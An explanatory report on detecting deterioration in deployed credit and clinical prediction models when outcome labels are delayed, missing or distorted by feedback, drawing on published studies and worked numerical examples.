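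Solozobov sorts proxies into seven kinds: changes in scores, changes in inputs, the model's uncertainty, disagreement between models, operational signs such as complaints, extrapolation from early labels, and approximate labels from other sources. He tested the first three on 590,540 card transactions, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. He trained a simple model on the first 30 days and altered the data in the five later windows. The combined proxies detected the change in every window when he added growing amounts of noise to three inputs, but in none when he changed the link between inputs and fraud without changing the inputs themselves.

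He also simulated label delays of 30 to 180 days and scored the evidence about the model from 0 to 1, according to how complete, fresh, reliable and representative it was. By day 60, the score was 0.418 with no change in the data and 0.242 after a change in the link. He chose the weights in this score by judgement, so the ranking is more informative than the numbers.

His companion study of 1.37 million loans from Lending Club, a US online lender, tested four monitors of scores, inputs and confidence over 11 years of data. When the study changed only the link between inputs and repayment, all four readings stayed exactly the same, as they must when no monitor uses labels. In the later years, ordinary changes in the borrowers had already pushed the combined score to its maximum, so an added fault could not raise it further, though the separate measurements still responded.

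### Estimating performance from confidence

If a model is well calibrated, its predictions can be used to estimate its performance without waiting for labels. If its predicted default risks for today's 600 loans add up to 30, the lender can expect a default rate of 5%. The lender can estimate accuracy the same way, because a prediction made with 90% confidence should be wrong one time in ten.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels and Distribution Shifts* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) uses this idea to estimate outcomes until labels arrive. A pending loan with a predicted risk of 8% counts as 0.08 of a default and 0.92 of a repayment, and the real result replaces these fractions once the lender has it. Any error in the interim figure comes from miscalibration.

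This limitation is serious because calibration often fails when the lender most needs the estimate. For example, the estimated default rate for workers at the closing employer stays at 5% while the true rate climbs.

Prati and de Faria tested their correction on synthetic streams and four real data sets. In some of the real settings, it recovered the model's *recall*, the share of positives the model identifies. It only partly corrected *precision* (the share of flagged cases that are positive), *specificity* (the share of negatives the model leaves unflagged) and the *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall.

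They also recommend charting recall and specificity instead of the overall error rate. Suppose the department's model misses 20% of urgent patients and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If a flu wave raises the share of urgent patients from 10% to 20%, the error rate rises from 6.5% to 8%, but recall and specificity stay at 80% and 95% because the model is no worse for either group. In the experiments, a detector based on these two measures raised no extra false alarms when the mix of outcomes changed, whereas detectors based on the error rate did.

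Other estimators adjust old labelled cases to resemble the new ones. *Importance weighting* gives more weight to old cases whose inputs have become more common. This is appropriate if different people are arriving. *Optimal transport* pairs new cases with old ones and carries the labels over. This is appropriate if the same people are arriving but a data fault has altered their records. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on a model that predicts which customers of a music service will leave. It simulates a drop in customer activity, a failed database join that sets half of the activity records to zero, and both together. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1.

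| What changed | Assuming no change in performance | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A database join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate only for the kind of change it assumes. When both changes happened together, the methods did worse than simply assuming that performance had not changed. The researchers therefore reproduce known data faults on old labelled cases and estimate the change in customers separately. This generally improved the estimates, but it requires records of what went wrong in the data pipeline.

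### Disagreement between models and predicted errors

Another approach is to ask whether alternative models, equally consistent with the training data, would make the same predictions. They tend to agree on familiar cases and disagree on unfamiliar ones, where the deployed model is also more likely to be wrong. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, built a monitor called D3M on this principle:

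1. Train the model so that its last layer is a probability distribution over possible weights, from which the monitor can draw many slightly different models.
2. Take batches of familiar cases, and record for each batch the largest share of predictions on which any of these models disagrees with the main one.
3. Compute the same number for each batch of new cases, and raise an alarm if it is among the highest 10% of the recorded values.

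The next table gives the share of harmful changes that D3M detected, averaged over ten runs, with an older method, Detectron, for comparison. Unlike D3M, Detectron has to keep the training data and adjust a model during monitoring.

| Data | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 50 cases | Detectron, 10 cases | Detectron, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 69% | 24% | 82% |
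| New photographs of familiar objects | 40% | 74% | 37% | 83% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 89% | 99% | 97% | 96% |

D3M detected most harmful changes from only 50 unlabelled cases, but its results were erratic. On the heart data, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs, and it did worse with 20 cases than with 10. The researchers also trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days. The model's performance hardly changed in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added older ones, performance fell and D3M detected the change.

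A 10% false alarm rate per batch is also far too high for daily use, since it would produce an alarm every ten days on average when nothing is wrong. The department would need a stricter cut-off or a CUSUM of the disagreement rates.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict the deployed model's errors. They adapt Podkopaev and Ramdas's test for harmful shifts, replacing the true errors with the share of cases that the second model flags as likely to have large errors. The second model doesn't have to predict the size of errors well, as long as it ranks most large errors above most small ones.

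In experiments on house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health data, these error predictors explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, but they flagged between 40% and 90% of the large errors. Fewer than 20% of the flags were wrong on the original data. After the data changed, the share was nearly always below 25%, although it sometimes reached 40%. The researchers created the changes by removing most of a subgroup from the training data and then reintroducing it. This favours the method, because the second model can learn which subgroups are prone to large errors.

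The false alarm guarantee assumes that, on average since deployment, cases the second model wrongly flags are no more common than they were in the original data. Suppose the second model has learned to flag self-employed applicants. If more of them apply but they have become reliable payers, wrongly flagged cases become more common and a false alarm may follow. The guarantee also does not cover missed faults. For example, the second model will not flag the workers at the closing employer, because they were easy cases last year.

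Like charts of inputs, both methods miss any change that leaves the inputs as they were. Only labels can reveal it.

### Spending a labelling budget

The emergency department can obtain those labels by having a clinician review a sample of cases. Suppose 100 patients arrive each day, the model misjudges 10% of them, and a fault raises this to 20%. After the fault begins, each reviewed case provides an average of 0.044 nats of evidence for it. If the clinician reviews five random patients a day and the department allows one false alarm a year, a CUSUM takes about 170 reviews, or 34 days, to detect the fault. Reviewing every patient would shorten this to 2.4 days, but the workload would be unsustainable.

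A better plan is to review few patients in normal times and many when something looks wrong. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, asks whether past labels are enough to decide when to switch, or whether the inputs also help. In Cao's method, a change in the inputs can only trigger more labelling. The alarm depends on the labels alone, so a harmless change in which patients arrive cannot push the false alarm rate above the permitted limit.

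Let A be the strictness of the false alarm limit, h the evidence per label after the change, and b the share of cases that the team labels in normal times. Cao proves that, when labels are scarce, any rule that decides from past labels alone has a worst-case delay of at least roughly

(ln A)/h + 1/b

cases. The first term is the time to gather evidence when labelling everything. The second is the wait for the next label. For example, if the team labels every hundredth case and the change comes just after one of them, it has to wait 99 cases for any new information. A harmful change that also shifts the inputs can trigger labelling during that gap, which removes the second term. At a 5% budget, the gap is only 20 patients, or about five hours for the department. At 0.2%, it is 500 patients, or five days.

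Cao tested this with two models trained on Californian census survey data, one to predict income and one to predict travel time. Cao then applied them to other states where they made more errors. The next table gives the average delays, measured in cases.

| Task | Share labelled in normal times | Delay when inputs trigger labelling | Delay of the best rule using past labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
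| Income | 1% | 1,063–2,030 | 3.4–3.6 times as long |
| Income | 0.2% | 1,245–2,230 | 12–13 times as long |
| Travel time | 1% | 838–1,029 | 4.4–4.6 times as long |
| Travel time | 0.2% | 858–1,051 | 18–19 times as long |

The advantage of using the inputs is convincing for these changes, because Cao chose the best of three competing rules after seeing the results, which favours the competing rules. The advantage disappears when the inputs stay the same. One test raised the travel-time model's error rate without changing its inputs. With a 0.2% budget, the input-triggered rule failed to detect the change within 200,000 cases in all 500 runs, while the rule based on past labels failed in two. A hybrid that gave each rule half of the budget failed in 49 runs, but it was almost as fast as the input-triggered rule when the inputs did change.

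The other drawback is that the input-triggered rule can request many labels even when the model is working well. In Washington, DC, the income model made fewer errors than in California (14.9% against 17.1%), but the people were different, so the rule requested more than 99% of all labels. A flu wave could likewise have the department reviewing every patient for weeks while its model works well. The budget limits labelling only while the inputs look normal, so the department also needs a plan for when reviewers run out of time.

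If clinicians review the patients who look most puzzling, they will find more errors than the model makes on average, and a CUSUM with a 10% baseline will raise a false alarm. Under Cao's rules, the team avoids this by deciding whether to label the next case before seeing it.

### Applicants whom the lender declines

The lender cannot buy its labels in this way, because no expert can determine today whether an applicant will repay. It can find out only by making the loan, so it never gets labels for the 400 people it declines each day.

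Suppose a fault halves the recorded income of some self-employed applicants, so the lender declines 50 people a day whom it would otherwise have approved. These people would have defaulted at the usual rate of 5%. The lender now makes 550 loans a day, and 5% of those borrowers default, as before. The approval chart will raise an alarm, but the credit committee may conclude that applicants have become weaker, and the repayment record contains no evidence against that.

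The approval rate may not reveal the fault either. If the lender always approves the 600 applicants with the best scores, 50 others replace those it wrongly declines, and the number of approvals stays the same. If these replacements default at a rate of 8%, the overall default rate rises only to 5.25%, which is too little for the CUSUM for 6.5% to detect promptly.

To learn about declined applicants, the lender can approve a small share of them at random. Suppose it approves 2%, or eight a day, and 20% of these loans default. If a repaid loan earns $300 and a default costs $1,700, then on average an ordinary loan earns $200 and a random approval loses $100. The scheme costs $800 a day, or about $290,000 a year. The fault costs $10,000 a day in lost profit if the lender doesn't replace the 50 applicants.

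The overall default rate among random approvals would hardly reveal the fault, because it falls only from 20% to 18.3%. Most declined applicants are still poor risks. The lender has to look at separate groups. Suppose it used to decline 25 self-employed applicants a day, of whom 20% would have defaulted, and now declines 75, of whom 10% would. If it approves 2% of these at random, it will approve 135 in 90 days. It would expect 27 defaults if its decisions were sound, but it will see only about 14, a gap of nearly three standard errors. With the label delay, finding this gap takes 180 days.

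The lender can get the answer sooner if it increases the share of declined applicants it approves at random once the approval chart raises an alarm. At 10%, it collects the same 135 loans in 18 days and has their labels about 108 days after the increase. This costs about $3,000 a day while the fault lasts. Because the lender knows each declined applicant's chance of a random approval, it can also use these loans to estimate results for all applicants, with the weighting described in the section on monitoring designs.

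Random approvals can also harm the borrowers, one in five of whom defaults. Smaller loans would limit the harm to both sides, but people may be more likely to repay them, which would make the results less representative. The lender could instead approve only applicants just below the cut-off. If 16% of them default, each loan loses only $20 on average. But if a fault gave good applicants very low scores, they would fall outside the sample, and the lender would not find out that it was turning them away.

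## How feedback hides a model's deterioration

*Feedback*, also called performativity, is the effect of a model's use on the outcomes that people later use to judge or retrain it. It can keep a chart flat while the model fails, or raise an alarm because the model is working, even if no labels are late or missing.

### Treatment changes the outcome

Suppose the emergency department adds a flag for patients who are likely to need intensive care within a day. Clinicians treat some of the flagged patients early, which lowers their risk. If the choice of whom to treat doesn't depend on risk, then among flagged patients

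observed risk = untreated risk × (1 − share treated × effect of treatment),

where the effect is the proportion by which treatment cuts the risk. With an untreated risk of 40%, half of the patients treated and the risk halved by treatment, the observed risk is 40% × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 30%.

Now suppose a fault in the laboratory system corrupts one of the model's inputs. The model starts to flag healthier patients, whose untreated risk is 33%. Clinicians notice that many flagged patients look well, and they treat only 18% of them. The observed risk is 33% × (1 − 0.18 × 0.5), which is still 30%. Early treatment used to keep 10 of every 100 flagged patients out of intensive care and now keeps out three, but the observed rate hasn't changed, so a chart of it can't reveal the deterioration at any alarm threshold.

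Such an exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but partial cancellation is likely whenever staff respond to a bad flag by ignoring it, because the worse flag lowers the observed rate and the loss of trust raises it. If clinicians still treated half of the flagged patients, the rate would fall by about 5 points, to 25%. If they treated 35%, it would fall by only 3 points, to 27%, and a CUSUM would take more than three times as long to detect the change.

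### When success looks like failure

By the same formula, a good model can look bad. If the untreated risk stays at 40% and clinicians start to treat 90% of flagged patients, the observed risk falls to 22%. A chart with a baseline of 30% will raise an alarm, and the model will seem to overestimate risk. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh argued in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019) that the better a model and its interventions work, the faster the model will appear to degrade.

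Retraining the model on these results can undo the success. Suppose the department flags patients whose predicted risk is above 30%. The retrained model learns that only 22% of such patients need intensive care, so the department stops flagging them. Clinicians then stop treating them early, and their risk returns to 40%. Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues warned of this in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims…* (2019), a reply to Lenert and colleagues. They recommend predicting each patient's risk if nobody intervenes, but acknowledge that this is much harder than ordinary prediction.

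Feedback also distorts the *AUC*, a common measure of how well a model ranks patients. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple case with one yes-or-no feature, in which clinicians previously treated either everyone or no one. If they now treat only high-risk patients and the treatment lowers everyone's risk, the AUC always falls. If they reserve a beneficial treatment for patients with a good prognosis, the AUC stays the same or rises, even when the new policy harms the other patients.

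Their example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital treats only the patients a model predicts will live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and with treatment 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survive for six months. If survival in the second group falls to 25% without treatment, the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.68. The model now predicts survival better because withholding treatment has lowered survival among the patients it already predicted would die sooner.

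Calibration would show a change here, since the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 25% survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model whose calibration stays steady is not necessarily useful. If 40% of a group had the event before deployment and 40% still do afterwards, acting on the model's predictions has not changed that group's outcomes. In a changing population, calibration could also stay steady because opposing changes cancel out, as in the department.

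*Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) gives another reason to distrust a falling AUC. Suppose a team averages a model's AUC on the treated and untreated patients in a randomised trial. Other things equal, the more closely the model's scores match how much each patient benefits from treatment, the lower this average is. A team that uses it to compare two models may therefore reject the one that better identifies patients whom treatment would help.

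### Retuned cut-offs

An organisation can also hide a model's errors by adjusting the cut-off. If the lender resets its cut-off every morning to approve the top 60% of scores, the approval rate will be 60% even if the scores no longer predict default. Suppose a fault shuffles the scores at random among applicants. The cut-off doesn't move either, because the distribution of scores is the same. If 5% of the applicants the lender used to approve would default, and 20% of those it used to decline would, the default rate among borrowers rises from 5% to 11%. An alarm on the approval rate never goes off, and the lender finds out only when the labels arrive.

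Charting the cut-off can reveal some faults. If an error lowers every applicant's score by the same amount, the approval rate stays at 60% but the cut-off falls overnight. A lender that retunes should therefore record each day's cut-off as a separate outcome stream.

### Staff who compensate

Staff can hide a model's failure by correcting its errors. Suppose the department's model misses half of the urgent patients, five a day, and wrongly flags five others. If nurses spot all ten errors and swap the patients' places in the queue, urgent patients still wait 10 minutes on average. So even the chart of truly urgent patients stays flat, although bad sorting would otherwise show up on it within days.

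The chart correctly shows that patients are safe for now, but their safety depends on the nurses. On a night when nobody has time to check the queue, the mean wait for urgent patients rises to 30 minutes. Counting swaps would have revealed the problem earlier. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) makes a related distinction between using a model, deciding on a treatment and carrying it out. Clinicians may change what the model recommends, and patients may not receive the treatment that clinicians intended, so a record that the model was running does not explain the results.

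### Errors that become labels

A model's errors are hardest to detect when they become the labels used to check it. Suppose the department skips the clinician's review and labels each patient by whether staff treated them as urgent. If staff follow the model, every patient it flags is recorded as urgent, and every urgent patient it misses is recorded as not urgent. The recorded error rate is then zero, although the model misjudges 10 of every 100 patients.

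A prediction can also cause the event it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to an applicant with a high predicted risk, and the higher payments cause the applicant to default. If the bank's model wrongly predicts an 8% default rate for a group whose rate would be 5% without the extra interest, and the extra interest raises the rate to 8%, the model will look perfectly calibrated.

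*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that does not offer a form of life support, in which a machine oxygenates the blood, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. They don't get the treatment and they die, so the retrained model predicts 0%. If the treatment has improved, the hospital will not find out, because these patients no longer receive it.

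Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this kind of loop with records of 31,269 intensive care patients, of whom about 10% died. They assumed that patients whom the model wrongly expects to die receive only palliative care, and then die. The simulation repeats four steps:

1. The model makes predictions for a new batch of patients.
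2. Survivors whom it wrongly predicted to die get the label "died".
3. The model retrains on data that include these labels.
4. The team resets the cut-off so that the *false positive rate*, the share of survivors flagged, returns to its target in the accumulated records.

The researchers then tested each version of the model on separate patients with correct labels. In one experiment, a logistic regression model's false positive rate started at 20% and kept rising over 50 updates. Calibration also got worse, but the AUC stayed stable. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, which hardly changed as the model flagged healthier and healthier patients.

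Resetting the cut-off also hid the harm. It kept the measured false positive rate at its target, but some of the recorded labels were wrong, so the true rate could rise. However, the feedback was stronger when the cut-off was left fixed, so resetting it slowed the damage.

In at least one experiment, the AUC did show the harm. When the researchers updated random forests, another type of model, year by year, the version with feedback had a lower AUC than a model trained on data up to 1997 and never updated. Without feedback, updating was clearly better than keeping the old model. Retraining to correct for drift may therefore be better or worse than doing nothing, depending on how the labels arise.

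Adam and colleagues suggest testing for feedback by checking whether recall has risen since deployment. A rise can be a bad sign, as an invented example shows. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would die if the model had no influence. The model flags 70 of those 100, along with 180 of the 900 who would survive.

| What happens after a flag | Recorded deaths | Recorded recall | Recorded false positive rate | Recorded precision |
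|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flag has no effect | 100 | 70% | 20% | 28% |
| All wrongly flagged patients die | 280 | 89% | 0% | 100% |
| Treatment saves half of the correctly flagged patients | 65 | 54% | 23% | 14% |

The model makes the same predictions in all three rows, but its performance looks best where it does the most harm and worst where it saves lives. Harmful and helpful effects can also offset each other, and a test for a rise in recall may then find nothing. Recall may also rise for reasons other than harm from the model, for example if an epidemic brings in patients whose risk is easy to recognise.

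Adam and colleagues also tried removing suspect cases before retraining. Dropping every patient the model had flagged worked best, and came close to removing exactly the wrong labels. Dropping only the flagged patients with the least confident predictions worked less well than dropping patients with positive labels at random. They describe their study as a worst-case analysis. Few clinicians would follow every prediction, and not every patient who receives palliative care by mistake would die.

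### Retraining a model that works

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) simulated the opposite effect, in which acting on a correct prediction prevents the event. The patient's record then pairs dangerous measurements with a good outcome, and a model retrained on many such records learns to underestimate their danger. The study used 130,000 critical care admissions from two US hospital systems.

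In one scenario, the researchers divided the records into ten periods, used a mortality model in each, changed some outcomes and retrained the model. They set the cut-off to find 90% of deaths. When only 5% of the model's correct warnings prevented a death, one round of retraining lowered specificity from 0.44 to 0.27, which raised false alarms from 56 to 73 per 100 survivors. The AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. The final version of the study, published in 2023, reports a relative loss of specificity of 9% to 39% after one retraining, depending on the conditions. The fall from 0.44 to 0.27 is a relative loss of 39%.

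This effect is surprisingly large given how few outcomes change, and a separate assumption may explain part of it. To represent patients whom staff neglect because of a low predicted risk, the simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of patients correctly predicted to be low-risk. Such deaths are hard to predict, so a model that must find 90% of all deaths has to flag many more people. The average results over all rounds would fit this explanation. Specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, but only to 0.41 when 50% did.

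One model's feedback can also affect another model. In a second scenario, a hospital used a model that predicts kidney injury and later trained a new model to predict death. Preventing a kidney injury can prevent a death, and 404 of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data were linked to kidney injury. When half of the first model's correct warnings worked, 185 of these deaths disappeared from the data. The new model's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.83, but its specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would probably have missed much of this decline.

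Vaid and colleagues tried two remedies. One gave the model an extra input recording whether staff had acted on each prediction, and the other left patients out of the training data if staff had acted on their predictions. In the retraining scenario, the remedies mostly restored the model's precision across different cut-offs, but not its specificity. Both require records of which predictions staff acted on.

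### Detecting drift that the model causes

Ordinary drift detectors don't identify the cause of a change. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, built a detector for drift that predictions cause, called CheckerBoard. It works like an experiment:

1. Divide cases into groups by one feature, such as income, and give every case in a group the same prediction, whatever the model's score.
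2. After a set number of cases, swap the predictions between groups.
3. Compare how the share of each kind of case changes when its prediction is correct and when it is wrong.

If low-income applicants become more common whenever the lender approves them and less common after each swap, the lender's decisions are probably causing the change, because a recession would not follow the schedule of swaps.

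The researchers tested CheckerBoard and two existing detectors on simulated streams of 100,000 cases. DDM, which responds to a rising error rate, missed the feedback in every scenario because the feedback lowered the error rate by making correctly classified cases more common. ADWIN, which monitored the inputs, detected all but the weakest feedback when the model was causing it, and did better than CheckerBoard. But it cannot distinguish drift caused by feedback from other drift.

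CheckerBoard raised false alarms in 0% to 20% of the experiments without feedback. Gower-Winter and colleagues ran the test at the 1% level, so a rate of 10% or 20% suggests that the test's assumptions don't hold, though they call the rates low. They also added artificial feedback to three real data sets. The method detected nearly all but the weakest feedback in data on loans and water quality, but none in data on card fraud, where only 0.17% of cases were positive.

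The method would also be expensive. Suppose the lender assigned 100 of its daily applications to the checkerboard and approved half of them regardless of risk. It would turn away about 30 people who would each have earned it $200 and accept about 20 who would each lose it $100, at a cost of $8,000 a day. In medicine, deliberately giving patients wrong predictions would usually be unethical. The simulated feedback changed only which cases arrived, so the tests don't show whether the method could detect treatment that changes a patient's outcome, or errors that become labels.

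### How much evidence comes from real deployments

There is very little evidence from real deployments. Adam and colleagues, Vaid and colleagues, and Gower-Winter and colleagues all simulated the feedback, even when they used real records. The newer work is mostly theoretical. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer proofs and numerical experiments, and Balcarcel and colleagues describe hypothetical cases. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models* (2025) proposes a way to evaluate models that keep updating while they guide treatment, and tests it by simulation. None of these studies documents a live model whose deterioration went unnoticed because of feedback.

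Some evidence supports the first step, that alerts change outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review from 2026, describes two non-randomised studies of alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In one, hospital mortality was 18.7% lower, in relative terms, among patients whose care team confirmed the alert within three hours. The review rates this study at serious risk of bias, because staff may respond faster to some kinds of patient or on better-staffed shifts. The other found a 17% relative reduction in mortality after a hospital introduced a model, adjusted for trends and the mix of patients.

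If treatment lowered the risk of the department's flagged patients by 17%, an untreated risk of 40% would appear in the records as 33%. The records would show the same figure if the flag had deteriorated, so that flagged patients had an untreated risk of 33%, and none of them were treated. Effects of the size these studies report could therefore hide or imitate a substantial deterioration.

The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that the problem is rare. A hospital that does not record which patients it treated because of a flag would struggle to recognise a case. Vaid and colleagues warn that without such records, the true effect of a model on care may be impossible to measure.

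### Telling success from failure

The department can learn something from the patients the model did not flag. The next table covers 1,000 patients, 100 of whom the model flags. Without early treatment, 76 of the 1,000 would need intensive care. Early treatment halves that risk, and only flagged patients receive it.

| Situation | Untreated risk of flagged patients | Share of flagged patients treated | Observed risk, flagged | Observed risk, unflagged | Patients needing intensive care |
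|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 40% | 50% | 30% | 4.0% | 66 |
| Worse flag, less treatment | 33% | 18% | 30% | 4.8% | 73 |
| Same flag, more treatment | 40% | 90% | 22% | 4.0% | 58 |
| Worse flag, same treatment | 29% | 50% | 22% | 5.2% | 69 |

When the observed risk of flagged patients falls to 22%, the other columns show whether the model is succeeding or failing. If more treatment caused the fall, fewer patients need intensive care overall. If the model got worse at flagging patients, the ones it misses raise the rate among unflagged patients.

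But these signals are weak. If 100 patients arrive each day, a CUSUM with the cautious threshold for one false alarm a year takes about five months to detect a rise in the rate among unflagged patients from 4.0% to 4.8%. A flu wave can also raise this rate when the model has no fault, and clinicians who spot and treat the patients the model missed will keep it down.

Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how often clinicians follow the model. They argue that if clinicians usually follow it, apparently poor performance could be a sign of success. But staff may also follow a flag that has become worse, so this measurement alone doesn't show whether the model has deteriorated. The department also needs to know how well the treatment works. It can then calculate the untreated risk by dividing the observed risk by (1 − share treated × effect), which gives 40% in the table's third row and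 29% in the fourth.

This calculation fails if clinicians choose whom to treat according to risk, as they usually should. Suppose the flag has not deteriorated, and half of the flagged patients have an untreated risk of 60% and the other half 20%. If clinicians treat the sicker half, the observed risk is 25%. Dividing by 0.75 gives an untreated risk of 33% instead of the true 40%, so the sound flag looks like the deteriorated one. Using only untreated patients also underestimates the risk, at 20%. Chen and colleagues describe removing this bias by pausing the intervention for a time or by choosing at random who receives it.

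## Monitoring designs that allow for feedback

If early treatment changes outcomes, a department can remove its effect by monitoring only untreated patients. In the earlier example, the department's flag deteriorates and clinicians treat 18% of flagged patients instead of half, so the rate of intensive care among all flagged patients stays at 30%. Among untreated flagged patients, the rate falls from 40% to 33%, provided that clinicians choose whom to treat without regard to risk. With ten patients flagged a day and the cautious threshold for one false alarm a year, a CUSUM of the untreated patients detects this fall in about three months.

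In *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) work out when such a chart is valid. They consider models that predict what will happen to a patient under standard care. One is TREWS, a sepsis warning system whose alerts prompt clinicians to give antibiotics. Clinicians' use of TREWS depended on their earlier experience with it, so the strength of the feedback probably changes over time. Their 2022 preprint of the same study reports some results differently.

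### Why average accuracy is biased

The untreated patients are not a fair sample, because clinicians treat mostly those with a high predicted risk. Suppose the model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 36 of the others would need intensive care, so the model misjudges 60 + 36 = 96 patients, or 9.6%. If clinicians treat half of the flagged patients, the error rate among the untreated is (30 + 36)/950 = 6.9%. If they treat 90%, the rate is (6 + 36)/910 = 4.6%. The model is the same in each case, so a chart of this error rate mainly shows how much clinicians trust it. In one of the published simulations, a CUSUM of the overall error rate raised far too many false alarms after trust changed.

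The outcome rate at a given predicted risk doesn't have this problem. If clinicians treat more of the patients with a predicted risk of 40%, fewer such patients remain untreated, but about 40% of those who do should still need intensive care. The chart therefore tests the model's calibration curve, which gives the outcome rate at each level of predicted risk.

### Two assumptions

The test is valid under either of two assumptions. The first is *no unmeasured confounding*, which means that among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. This holds if clinicians rely only on the model. If they also consider blood pressure, the chart has to compare patients with the same predicted risk and the same blood pressure.

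The second assumption allows clinicians to use information that nobody recorded, such as how ill a patient looks, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. Let r_t(q) be the outcome rate that all patients with predicted risk q would have without treatment at time t, and u_t(q) the rate among those who were in fact untreated. The assumption is

r_t(q) − u_t(q) = h(q),

where h(q) does not depend on time. The bias then cancels when the team compares two dates. If clinicians treat the sicker half of the flagged patients, as in the earlier example with risks of 60% and 20%, the untreated rate is 20% instead of the true 40%. If everyone's risk falls by 7 points, the two rates become 13% and 33%, so the chart measures the fall correctly even though both of its readings are too low.

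Constant bias is a strong requirement, because the bias can change even when clinicians decide in the same way as before. Suppose the flag instead deteriorates by picking up fewer of the sicker patients, so that they make up 32.5% of flagged patients rather than half. This again lowers the average risk to 33%. If clinicians still recognise and treat all the sicker patients who are flagged, the untreated rate stays at exactly 20%. The bias shrinks from 20 points to 13, and the chart does not detect the deterioration.

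Feng and colleagues give conditions that would rule this out. The unmeasured factor must stay equally common over time, and the change must add the same amount of risk at every level of that factor. Clinicians' trust in the model can change over time, but the model must only add to the treatments they would have given without it.

### A CUSUM with a moving threshold

The ordinary CUSUM requires a known baseline and a chosen size of change, but a hospital that installs a model built elsewhere usually has neither. Feng and colleagues therefore use a *score-based CUSUM*, where the score measures how strongly an outcome suggests that the baseline relationship has shifted in some direction.

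For a logistic regression on the predicted risk, the score has two parts: the residual Y − p, and that residual multiplied by the predicted risk. Y is 1 if the patient needs intensive care and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability under the baseline. For every possible changepoint, the chart sums each part from that point to the present and adds the absolute values of the two sums. It then keeps the largest result. The second part can reveal changes that cancel out in the first. If the outcome rate rises by 7 points among patients with a predicted risk of 10% and falls by 7 points among equally many with a predicted risk of 50%, the residuals still average zero, but the residuals multiplied by predicted risk average −0.014.

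The team re-estimates the baseline as data arrive, but computes each patient's score from estimates based only on earlier patients. It sets the threshold with a bootstrap:

1. Collect outcomes from an initial period in which nothing is wrong, and fit the baseline relationship.
2. For each new batch of untreated patients, keep their real predictions but draw artificial outcomes from the fitted baseline. Do this for thousands of artificial streams.
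3. Compute the chart for every stream, allowing for the error in the estimated baseline.
4. Set the threshold so that only the share of streams allotted to this batch exceeds it.
5. Drop those streams and continue with the rest.

If a 10% false alarm probability is spread evenly over 100 batches, one stream in 1,000 is allowed to cross the threshold per batch. Feng and colleagues made sure that at least five streams crossed at each batch, which requires 5,000 streams in this example. Because the streams contain the real predictions, the threshold adapts when growing trust in the model removes high-risk patients from the untreated group.

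The guarantee covers a fixed monitoring period and becomes exact only as the initial sample grows. In simulations with a target false alarm rate of 10%, the actual rate was higher when the initial sample was small. It approached the target as the sample grew, even though the share of patients treated changed halfway through.

### How trust affects the delay

A valid test can still be slow. If clinicians treat 90% of the department's flagged patients, only one a day goes untreated, and detecting the fall from 40% to 33% takes about 18 months.

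The preprint simulated three levels of trust. In the first, treatment was unrelated to the prediction, and in the second, the chance of treatment equalled the predicted risk. In the third, called over-trust, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and nearly nobody below it. When the change was largest among high-risk patients, more trust lengthened the delay substantially. When low-risk patients changed as much as high-risk ones, trust made little difference, because the untreated group still contained many people whose risk had changed. A team that expects problems among the patients it usually treats therefore can't rely on this chart alone.

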